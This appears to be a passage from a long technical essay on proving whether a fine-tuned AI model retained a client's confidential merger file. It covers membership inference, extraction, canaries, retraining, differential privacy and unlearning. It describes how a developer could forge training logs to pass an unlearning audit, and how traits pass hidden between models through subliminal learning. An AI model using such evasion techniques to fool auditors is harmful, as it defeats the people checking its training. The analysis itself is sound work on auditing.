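An expert testing the merger file could easily repeat the early mistake. If she compared A's emails about the merger with emails the same executives wrote two years later, her test might pick up the name of the deal. She can check for this by training a classifier on the words alone, without using the model. If the classifier can separate the two sets, she needs better controls.

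### Stronger tests and fainter traces

These results left open whether the tests were too weak or the traces too faint. To run LiRA properly, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical pretraining conditions, in which a model reads its data once and the amount of data is matched to the model's size. In a separate run, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compared 18 tests on texts matched for quality, date and vocabulary. Two methods, including the simple zlib adjustment, reached the best average AUC of 0.68.

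Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to an ideal test. They repeated the second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens, and inserted documents of their own. They prepared these documents in matched pairs and flipped a coin to decide which one of each pair to insert. For comparison, they used the official model, which had trained on the same data in the same order, but without the insertions. In practice, a tester would almost never have such a closely matched reference model.

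In 4,832 pairs where the model was trained on the inserted document once, that document gained more probability than its partner 85.4% of the time, so a single exposure does leave a trace. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with a better score. The gain varied so much between documents that a large gain was weak evidence that any particular document had been inserted.

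Repetition and a larger file would both improve A's chances. The test detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each. When Banaei and colleagues pooled the evidence, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. The merger file is thousands of pages long, so a test of the whole file could succeed where a test of one board paper would fail. A positive result wouldn't show which pages caused it, though, and the ceiling price might not be on any of them.

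Pooling also magnifies the error from a bad comparison. Training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting others that it had never seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 such unseen papers with unseen forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The expert would also need 87 pairs instead of 13 if the reference model were the version from just before the second stage. Of the possible reference models in the merger dispute, the firm is most likely to have kept the version from before fine-tuning.

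Fine-tuning can leave much stronger traces, because the dataset is small and the model usually trains on it several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. They measure how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the probability of each correct token, and divide the total rise by the total fall. For the small model GPT-2, their method identified 66.3% of Wikipedia training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

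The same test can also fail almost completely. On news articles, it caught 82.6% of the training texts after ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2, but only 1.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. Detection also varies with the kind of text. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports a test that caught 38.8% of the news texts used to fine-tune a Llama model, but only 1.2% of the texts from a healthcare dataset. The test used a reference model trained on other texts from the same dataset, so a poor reference is unlikely to explain the difference.

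### What a hit proves

A hit may come from a near copy of the tested text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on news articles, many of which newspapers reprint with small changes. They set their test to a 1% false-positive rate on articles with no near copies in the training data. The test then flagged 99.7% of the articles that were absent from the data but had a near copy in it. The researchers recommend that testers claim only that the model was trained on the article or something very like it. That weaker claim is usually enough for A. If the firm deleted the final memo but missed a draft, a hit on the memo would correctly indicate that the model was trained on the secret, even though the memo itself was not in the data.

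A hit also doesn't mean that anyone can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly, 713 of which were in the training data. Even the easiest of these to extract would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

Membership scores add little to targeted extraction, in which someone knows the start of a text and wants the rest. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, had a model write 20 continuations for each of 15,000 openings, then used various scores to choose among them. Choosing by the model's probability found the true continuation for 49.0% of the openings, and choosing by the best membership score found it for 49.2%. The scores were somewhat more useful for judging which of the chosen continuations were correct. At a threshold where 5% of the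 wrong ones were accepted, 44.8% of the right ones were accepted using the best score, compared with 39.4% using the model's probability.

They also fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails that contained phone numbers. Given the preceding text, the models produced 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers that had appeared only once, whereas Noor and colleagues' Gemma model produced none of the secrets it had seen only once. Plain probability separated the correct numbers from the wrong ones with an AUC above 0.9. B's lawyers would therefore gain little from a sophisticated membership test if they could read the model's probabilities.

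Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To accuse the firm fairly, A must know how often a model that never saw the file would score as high. An outsider can't measure this without training such models, which requires the rest of the data and the training recipe. Testing matched control documents doesn't fully solve the problem, because it gives a false-positive rate for documents of the same kind, and a model that never saw this particular document may still happen to predict it unusually well.

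Comparing the text with alternative versions can also fail. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because people discuss him so much online. Similarly, a model could learn details of A's merger from press coverage without being trained on the file.

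The objection is strong when an outsider accuses the developer of a huge commercial model, but weaker in a dispute over fine-tuning. There, the firm has the data and the training procedure, and a court could order it to repeat the fine-tuning without A's file. If 99 models trained this way all score lower than the firm's model, the expert can claim a false-positive rate of 1%. If the court can afford only 19, she can claim a rate of 5%.

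### Planting a marker in advance

A could have made the test easier by planting a canary, which is a random marker that appears nowhere else. For example, it could have added a random nine-digit reference number to each document before giving it to the firm. The expert would later have the model rank the true number against others that A might equally well have drawn. If the model never saw the number, every rank is equally likely. The chance that the true number ranks among the top *k* of *N* candidates is therefore

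$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

Counting a rank in the top 10 of 1,000 as a positive gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The expert doesn't need to train any other models or find matched documents. Because the number was drawn at random, it also can't rank high just for being easy to guess, as A's ceiling price might.

The guarantee holds only if A draws the number at random and nobody repeats it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a meaningless string that people are unlikely to read or discuss. A also has to plant the string before the firm trains the model, so it is too late to do this for the merger file.

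Canaries help A prove that the firm used its documents, but they are much less useful to a firm trying to prove it didn't. The firm might have stripped out the reference numbers while preparing the data, or removed only those numbers after learning about them. Even if it did neither, the model may have retained the price but not a random number, so failing to find the canary is little evidence about the rest of the file.

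### A thousand questions without a leak

Cooper and colleagues write that a text's failure to reach their threshold is "*not* evidence against memorization". This is the right default when nobody knows how often the test misses memorized text. If someone has measured the miss rate, a negative result does count as evidence, and one can calculate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose the firm's expert asks the model about A's ceiling price 1,000 times, starting afresh each time, and it never gives the figure. If the model leaks the price with probability *r* on each try, the chance of seeing no leak is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

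$$r = 1-0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

So she can say with 95% confidence that the model leaks the price in no more than about 0.3% of tries. At that rate, if B's lawyers and their software sent the model 100,000 similar queries, it would reveal the price about 300 times. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 clean answers can't establish that.

For example, a model that leaks at a rate of one in 100,000 queries, about what Hayes and colleagues found for their most extractable text, would pass the expert's test 99% of the time. But it would have a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 100,000 queries. To be 95% confident that the chance of any leak over that many queries is below 5%, the expert would need about 5.8 million tries without a leak.

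Even then, the result would cover only questions like the ones she asked. If she tested the model by asking directly for the price, the leak rate could be completely different when B's lawyers ask it to draft a settlement offer. For a short secret, she should also directly calculate the probability that the model outputs the figure, which can reveal a very small risk.

### How far a clean result should move a judge

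Suppose the judge starts by assuming a 50% chance that the model has retained the merger file. The expert's test detects 60% of models that have retained the file and clears 99% of those that haven't. In 200 such cases, the test would miss 40 of the 100 models that had retained the file and clear 99 of the 100 that hadn't. Of the 139 clean results, 40 would be wrong, so a clean result lowers the probability that this model has retained the file only from 50% to about 29%.

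If the test catches 95% of retained files, it misses only 5, and the probability falls to about 5%. For any catch rate *s*, and any share *c* of clean models that the test clears,

$$\text{odds after a clean result}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-s}{c}$$

The weaker test is much better at showing that a model was trained on the data than at showing that it wasn't. A positive result would raise the probability that it was from 50% to 98%, because the test almost never flags a clean model. Researchers usually set their tests this way, which suits A. For a firm trying to show that its model is clean, a 1% false-positive rate is the least relevant figure to advertise.

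The catch rate for the merger file is usually unknown, and published rates vary widely. Each row below assumes even odds, before the test, that the model was trained on the file, and that the test clears 99% of clean models.

| Test and setting | Catch rate | Probability of retention after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker test in the example | 60% | 29% |
| Stronger test in the example | 95% | 5% |
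| Banaei and colleagues, document seen once | 3.8% | 49% |
| Banaei and colleagues, paper seen eight times | 79% | 18% |
| Ilić and colleagues, GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning on news | 82.6% | 15% |
| Ilić and colleagues, GPT-2, LoRA fine-tuning on news | 1.5% | 50% |
| *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, healthcare texts | 1.2% | 50% |

The published rates are somewhat unfair to the firm because they count every training text that the test misses, including texts that left nothing in the model. The catch rate for texts that a model retained could be higher, but the firm can't assume that it is 95%.

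The probability after a clean result also depends on the judge's starting estimate. If the firm fine-tuned the model on the file many times and the price appears in forty documents, the judge might reasonably start at 90%. A clean result would then lower the probability that the model has retained the file to 78% with the weaker test, or 31% with the stronger one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) shows the same effect for hits. A much larger share of LiRA's hits were false when few of the tested records were in the training data and the developers had trained the model to avoid overfitting.

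Running several weak tests helps the firm less than it would if the tests were independent, because most membership tests process the same token probabilities in slightly different ways and so tend to miss the same texts. Five clean results from independent tests, each with a 60% catch rate, would lower the probability from 50% to about 1%. But when Al Sahili and colleagues combined all their scores, accuracy rose only from 78.4% for the best single score to 80.0%.

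A firm could also loosen the threshold. In the larger of Al Sahili and colleagues' experiments, the best score could catch 95% of the correct continuations only by also accepting 43% of the wrong ones. If a test of the merger file had the same error rates, a clean result would lower the probability that the model had trained on the file from 50% to about 8%. But a firm whose model had never trained on the file would still fail the test 43% of the time.

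### Measuring the catch rate

To claim the 95% figure, the firm has to show that its test finds files like A's when they are in the training data. The expert could write invented merger documents, each with its own secret price, and add them to a copy of that data. The firm would fine-tune a new model on the copy exactly as it trained the original, and the expert would run the test on each invented document. If the firm says it removed A's file after training, it must apply the same removal method to some of the invented documents, and the expert must check whether the test still detects what the method leaves behind.

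If the test detects all 59 invented documents, we can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of documents like them. If it misses one, we need 93 documents to make the same claim.

The invented documents have to resemble the real ones in everything that affects the catch rate, including the kind of text, the training method and how often each secret appears. A secret that stands out from the surrounding text may be easier to memorize and detect than A's price, which would make the test look better than it is. A's expert should therefore help choose the invented documents. Some of them may leave no trace, and counting those as misses makes the catch rate look too low, but that error is in A's favor. If the test catches only 35 of the 59, its catch rate is about 60%, and a judge who started at even odds should still put the chance that the model holds the merger file at 29%.

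## Retraining, mathematical guarantees and training records

Extraction and membership tests examine a finished model, so a judge always has to ask how often they miss something. The firm could avoid that question by proving how it made the model. If neither A's file nor anything derived from it was used in training, the weights can't have retained the file.

### Starting again without the file

To retrain, the firm would delete A's file from the training data, go back to the general model it started from and repeat the fine-tuning on the rest. It can't simply subtract A's contribution from the weights, because every later update started from weights that A's file had already changed.

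*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses retraining to define what unlearning should achieve. Because the software shuffles the documents randomly during training, the same data can produce many different models. A method unlearns A's file if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the file would. Retraining without the file meets this definition automatically. Xu and colleagues point out that agreeing with a retrained reference model on a finite list of prompts isn't enough to meet it.

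The cost of retraining depends on when the confidential data entered the training. Repeating a fine-tuning run on one firm's documents is usually affordable. If the data were in the pretraining set, the developer would have to repeat the whole run, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model, and repeat it again if another owner objected.

Retraining also removes only what the firm deleted, and the firm may miss some material. The bank that financed A's merger may be another client, with a copy of the board paper in its own file. A partner may have summarized the deal in a guide for junior lawyers. A search for "$340 million" wouldn't find "three-forty" in an email. The firm may even have used the tainted model to draft some of the remaining documents. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to what the model learned.

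Extraction and ranking tests are therefore still useful after retraining, to check whether the search missed anything. If the retrained model ranks A's true price first among 200 candidates and the general model doesn't, the price is probably still in the training data.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a way to retrain that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no updates exchanged between models. The developer then combines the models' outputs by vote to produce each answer. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it.

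Suppose the firm has 500 clients with files of equal size and divides them among 20 shards, 25 clients to a shard. Training on everything costs $200,000. To remove A, the firm retrains one model on the files of the 24 other clients in A's shard. That costs 24/500 of the total, or $9,600, whereas full retraining without A would cost about $199,600.

This works only if A's documents are all in one shard. If the firm had assigned its documents to shards at random, removing 20 of them would affect about 13 of the 20 shards, and removing a file of thousands of pages would affect them all.

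Slicing reduces the computation needed for retraining a little further. The developer adds each shard's data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each addition, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the document was added. With 50 slices, this cuts the computation by a factor of 25.5 if the document was in the last slice, but only by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

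Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, it handled eight removal requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

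This design suits language models poorly. They need a lot of varied text, and each of the 20 models would see only a twentieth of it. The firm could reduce this problem by starting each model from the same general model, but all 20 would still have to run to generate each token.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a more practical successor. Its language model consists of experts, which are separate sets of weights, and a router that selects which experts process a piece of text. Each data owner trains an expert independently on its own closed dataset, and whoever runs the model can leave an expert out without retraining. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved performance by an average of 41%. Like separate LoRA components, such experts would let a firm exclude A's data when working for B, provided that A's documents had not shaped the router or any other expert.

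### A limit on every possible test

A developer can also train on a record while limiting how much the record can affect the result. Differential privacy defines that limit. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

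Epsilon limits how much more likely the record can make any outcome, and delta is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Apart from that allowance, the record makes no difference if epsilon is 0, and can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely if epsilon is 1.

Certified removal applies the same idea to unlearning. It compares the unlearned model *U* with a model *R* retrained without the forget set:

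$$e^{-\varepsilon}\left(\Pr[R\in S]-\delta\right)\le\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R\in S]+\delta$$

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to Guo and colleagues (2020). If epsilon and delta are both 0, the definition is the same as exact retraining.

Both definitions limit how well any test can work. Let *S* be all the models that an expert's test would flag as trained on the record. The two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy are then the test's true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR), so

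$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With an epsilon of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the expert's test catches at most about 2.7% of the models trained on the record. At an epsilon of 8, the formula allows a catch rate of 2,981%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the models that the test clears gives a second bound:

$$\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\text{FPR})$$

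At an epsilon of 8, this still allows the test to catch 99.97%.

The definition also limits what B's lawyers could learn about the ceiling price. Suppose that with a model that never saw A's file, they would have a 0.5% chance of guessing $340 million. The last column below shows how far the firm's model could raise that chance, if the guarantee covers everything in the training data that reveals the price. Delta is small enough to ignore.

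| Epsilon | Highest catch rate at 1% false positives | Highest chance of settling on the true price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These limits hold for every method, including ones nobody has invented yet, regardless of what else B's lawyers know or how much computing power they have. No extraction or membership test can establish limits that general. A small epsilon also makes membership tests nearly useless to A. At an epsilon of 1, a hit can raise the probability that the model trained on the record from 50% to at most about 73%.

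The usual way to get such a guarantee is DP-SGD. At each training step, the software draws a random batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the weights. It scales down any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, and adds enough random noise to obscure the effect of any single example. An accounting program calculates epsilon and delta from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

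A single epsilon and delta can make this protection look weaker than it is. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examined one DP-SGD run. The full analysis showed that a test with a 10% false-positive rate could catch at most 61% of training records, while the reported epsilon and delta gave a limit of 99.95%. The paper recommends reporting Gaussian DP instead, which fits DP-SGD almost exactly. By that measure, a test on the same run with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most roughly 22% of training records. So if a firm reports an epsilon of 8, the expert should ask for the full calculation before she dismisses the guarantee.

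Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy isn't unlearning, because each record keeps a small influence on the model. Removing that influence entirely would require an epsilon of 0, and the model would then learn nothing. The objection is good if the law entitles someone to complete erasure, but it matters less in the merger dispute, where the court wants to know whether B's lawyers could learn anything useful. A 1.4% chance of finding the price, instead of 0.5%, might satisfy Justice Sopinka's test of reasonable measures, though Lord Millett might still call it a real risk.

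Certifying removal after ordinary training is much harder. Guo and colleagues' method makes one calculated correction to the weights and hides the remaining error with noise. It works for simple models, such as linear ones. For more complex models, it needs a main network trained on public data or with differential privacy, and it certifies removal only from a simple layer on top. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that nobody can usually trace how a language model has absorbed the data, so it is hard to certify that a method has removed them. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore offer no such guarantee.

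Even a certified model may differ from a retrained one on inputs close to the forgotten data. Hsu and colleagues show that an unlearned image classifier may still recognize a slightly altered version of a forgotten image that a retrained classifier gets wrong. In one experiment, this happened for more than 7% of the forgotten images.

### One guarantee for the whole file

Most guarantees cover a single training record, but A's file contains thousands of them. If each record has a guarantee of (ε, δ), the simplest rule for a group of *k* records gives

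$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)$$

If the ceiling price appears in 40 documents and each document is protected with an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for the price is 40, a guarantee too weak to be useful. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but people who contribute more records still get weaker protection. In the Enron emails used in the paper, half the senders had written at most two messages, while one had written 5,049.

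A developer can instead protect everything from one source as a unit. One way is to use no more than a fixed number of records from each source and add enough noise to hide that many. Another is to average the changes that each source's records would make to the model, limit the size of that average and add noise. Chua and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With up to ten emails from each sender, models trained with the first method had a perplexity of 19.5 without noise, 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1. On book summaries, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 to 27.3.

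A law firm would find this difficult because it has so few clients. DP-SGD divides the noise by the number of units in each batch. Google's VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, used batches of about 518,000 text sequences. A firm with 500 clients that treats each client as a unit can put at most 500 units in a batch. If the other settings were the same, the noise in each averaged update would be about 1,000 times as large, and the model might learn very little.

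The firm also has to decide which records belong to A. If the bank's file contains a copy of A's board paper, a guarantee for A's own file doesn't cover that copy, and retraining without A's file would still include it.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has only a billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and no larger one appears to have followed by late 2026. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

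The model performs much worse than a similar one trained without a privacy guarantee. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 39.1, below both Gemma 3 (61.0) and GPT-2 (47.9). Google estimates the overall gap at about five years of progress.

The firm can avoid part of that loss in quality. A's file entered only in fine-tuning, so the firm could start from an ordinary general model and apply differential privacy only to the fine-tuning. Google's report warns that this can create a false sense of security because it leaves the pretraining data unprotected, but none of A's secrets are in that data. Quality still suffers. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning has lowered scores on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, by several points, even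 with LoRA.

Google ran the 50-token test on about a million of VaultGemma's training passages and found no memorization, even allowing for small differences. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi then tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public dataset. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. The study didn't include a comparison set of passages absent from the training data, so some of these matches may reflect predictable text rather than memorization. But one match was the second half of a long, random-looking code, which would be very hard to predict.

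The two results are compatible, because Google's guarantee treats each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact found in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact found in many. The guarantee is also weaker for a long document. A 10,000-token memo fills about ten sequences, so the simple group rule raises its epsilon from 2 to 20 and its delta to almost 1%.

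Differential privacy may still protect secrets better in practice than its mathematical guarantee implies. Noor and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5, and none of the four models produced any of the planted secrets, even those that appeared 50 times. Limiting how much each example could change the model, without adding noise, helped much less. With only that limit, Llama 3.2 1B produced at least half the secrets that appeared 50 times, whereas with no protection it had reached that level at ten appearances.

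For a secret repeated 50 times, the simple group rule gives an epsilon of 250, so the formal guarantee can't explain the result. The firm could still use the result as experimental evidence, but that evidence is limited. None of the 80 secrets at the highest frequency were extracted, which is compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 3.7%.

### Two histories for the same weights

If the firm claims that it retrained the model or used private training, A can't verify the claim by looking at the weights, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows.

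Their argument starts from the way a model learns. At each step, the software averages the changes suggested by a batch of *b* examples:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$$

Here *w* stands for the weights, *η* for the learning rate, and the last term for the change computed from example *x<sub>i</sub>*. Different batches can produce almost the same average change. If a batch of 1,000 passages included A's memo, the firm may be able to find another 1,000 passages, without the memo, that would have given almost the same weights. If it does this for every step that used A's file, it has a plausible training history in which the same model was never trained on the file. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

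They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one that best reproduced the original update. With batches of 1,000, the difference in the weights was about one in a million. It stayed below one in 10,000 even when they drew the replacement batches from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training data.

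Some researchers count a model as unlearned if its weights are close to those that training without the data could have produced. Forging makes that definition useless, because the firm could meet it without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the firm ran a particular procedure.

This doesn't weaken A's evidence from extraction. If the model outputs the memo, B's lawyers can read it, even if some other dataset might have led to the same weights. The experiment may also overstate how easily a firm could forge a training history. Handwritten digits closely resemble each other, while few passages in other clients' files would push a model towards A's ceiling price. But one passage in a batch of 1,000 affects the average so little that a rough check might not detect its absence.

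*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit. It proposes checking instead whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the removed information. A tester can measure this, but it brings back the problem of what the test might miss.

### Checking the training records

The firm could keep a detailed log of its training. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed earlier, the log contains saved copies of the weights, the examples used between one copy and the next, and the training settings. An auditor reruns some of the steps and checks that she gets the same weights, allowing for small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

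Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to catch someone who steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. The thief has no log and would have to invent a whole one. A firm that only pretends to have retrained already has a genuine log, and needs to replace only the batches that contained A's documents. The forged log may pass the audit because every step in it is plausible. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter audit might catch their particular forgeries, but they expect forgers to improve too. The dispute has continued. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites several newer ways to verify unlearning, along with a 2024 paper, "Verification of machine unlearning is fragile".

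Forging a log depends on being able to choose the batches afterwards. The auditor can prevent that by recording a digital fingerprint of the cleaned dataset before training starts and choosing the random order of the documents herself. A log with any other order would then fail her check. Thudi and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach, verifiable computation, in which the computer produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a specified program on specified data. Such a proof can keep the data secret, which would suit a firm whose training set contains 499 other clients' files. But for a large model, producing the proof would take far more computation than the training itself. The proof also wouldn't show that the specified data were free of paraphrases of A's memo.

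For the merger dispute, supervised retraining is simpler. If the firm's general model is public and was released before the merger, the expert can download it and know that it wasn't trained on A's file. She searches the cleaned dataset for remaining traces of the merger, under a court order that protects the other clients, and then fine-tunes the model on a machine she controls. She doesn't have to work out how the firm made its old model, because B's lawyers can use the new one.

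A claim of differential privacy needs similar supervision. Nobody can read epsilon from the weights, and a firm could report a small value even if it made a programming error or left out the noise. The expert should check the code that limits each example's influence and adds the noise, as well as the final calculation of epsilon.

### Models made from a tainted model

By the time A objects, the firm may have used its model to make others. If the original model has a guarantee from differential privacy or certified removal, that guarantee also covers anything made from it, for example by fine-tuning, merging or compressing, as long as the firm doesn't use A's data again. This is because, as Hsu and colleagues explain, no further processing can make two indistinguishable models easier to tell apart. If the original has no guarantee, the models made from it don't get one from it either.

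Further fine-tuning starts from the tainted weights, so the new model is tainted too. The added training may lead the model to output memorized text, or may barely reduce the memorization, as the experiments on GPT-4o and on Li and colleagues' medical model showed.

Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. If both started from the general model *W*, and fine-tuning changed one by Δ₁ and the other by Δ₂, the merged model is

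$$W+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2$$

The merged model keeps half of every change that came from A's file. That may be too little for it to reproduce the memo but enough for it to rank the true price first. The expert would have to test the merged model itself, because a clean result for either parent wouldn't show that the merged model is clean.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an old one, the teacher. Some researchers use it to make unlearning harder to reverse. The student can be trained without A's file or any of the teacher's weights. But if the teacher's answers contain the price, or advice based on A's habits, the student can learn either from those answers.

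Filtering those answers may not be enough, because of subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues removed everything from the teacher's output that wasn't a plain list of numbers. A student whose teacher preferred owls still named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved that if both start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

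A preference for owls is a broad tendency, so A's bargaining habits seem more likely to pass between models this way than a single figure such as the ceiling price. If the effect depends on LoRA, the risk also depends on how the firm fine-tuned the student.

Training the student privately doesn't necessarily solve this. *DP-OPD* (2026) distilled a version of GPT-2 into a model about a tenth of its size. Its guarantee comes entirely from the noise added to the student's updates, and it protects the texts used to train the student. It wouldn't cover a secret that only the teacher had learned from A's file, because the teacher influences every update. Some earlier methods also train the teacher privately, and a firm that distills a tainted model would need to do the same.

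Courts should presume that taint passes to any model made from a tainted one, including a distilled student, but let the firm rebut the presumption. For a fine-tuned or merged model, the firm would need the same evidence as for the original. For a student, it should be enough to show that the student started from a different base model, since the known hidden route generally fails between different base models, and that it trained only on text that an expert had searched for A's information. A firm that kept no record of which models it made from which can't show any of this, and A can't tell how many models to ask about.

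## What unlearning methods do and how benchmarks score them

Most unlearning methods adjust a finished model and give no mathematical guarantee, so a firm that used one would have to rely on test scores. The firm would also need the merger file again, because these methods work by training the model on the text they are meant to remove. The file has gone back to A, so A would have to lend it to the firm or let the expert do the work.

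### Four ways to change a model

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, describe the usual objective. The algorithm looks for weights *θ* that make a sum of two losses as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the rest of its training data, called the retain set, or if its predictions there change. The setting *λ* balances the two.

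The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so each step makes the text of A's memo less probable. Its forget loss is the average log-probability of that text, which has no lower limit. The algorithm can therefore keep reducing the loss long after the model has stopped producing the memo, and it may ruin the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It adapts a technique that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, but uses only the rejected answer. If *r* is the current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss for that answer is

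$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where *β* is a setting that the developer chooses. The loss approaches zero as *r* does, so the algorithm gains little by going further. With *β* = 1, once an answer has become 100 times less probable, NPO pushes only about 2% as hard as gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output:

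$$L_{\text{forget}}=\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2$$

Here *h* stands for the activations in one layer when the model processes text *x*, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets its length. After training, the memo produces noise in that layer, so later layers get little usable information from it. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

The fourth method trains the model on substitute answers. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft replaced expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books with generic ones, and used the model's own predictions to estimate what a reader who didn't know the books might expect next. They then fine-tuned the model on those predictions. Wu and Zhou note that later analyses still found traces of the books. Other researchers train the model to refuse, with answers such as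 "I'm drawing a blank on that one." A firm could also teach its model a false ceiling price, which B's lawyers might then rely on.

### Why the objective rewards silence

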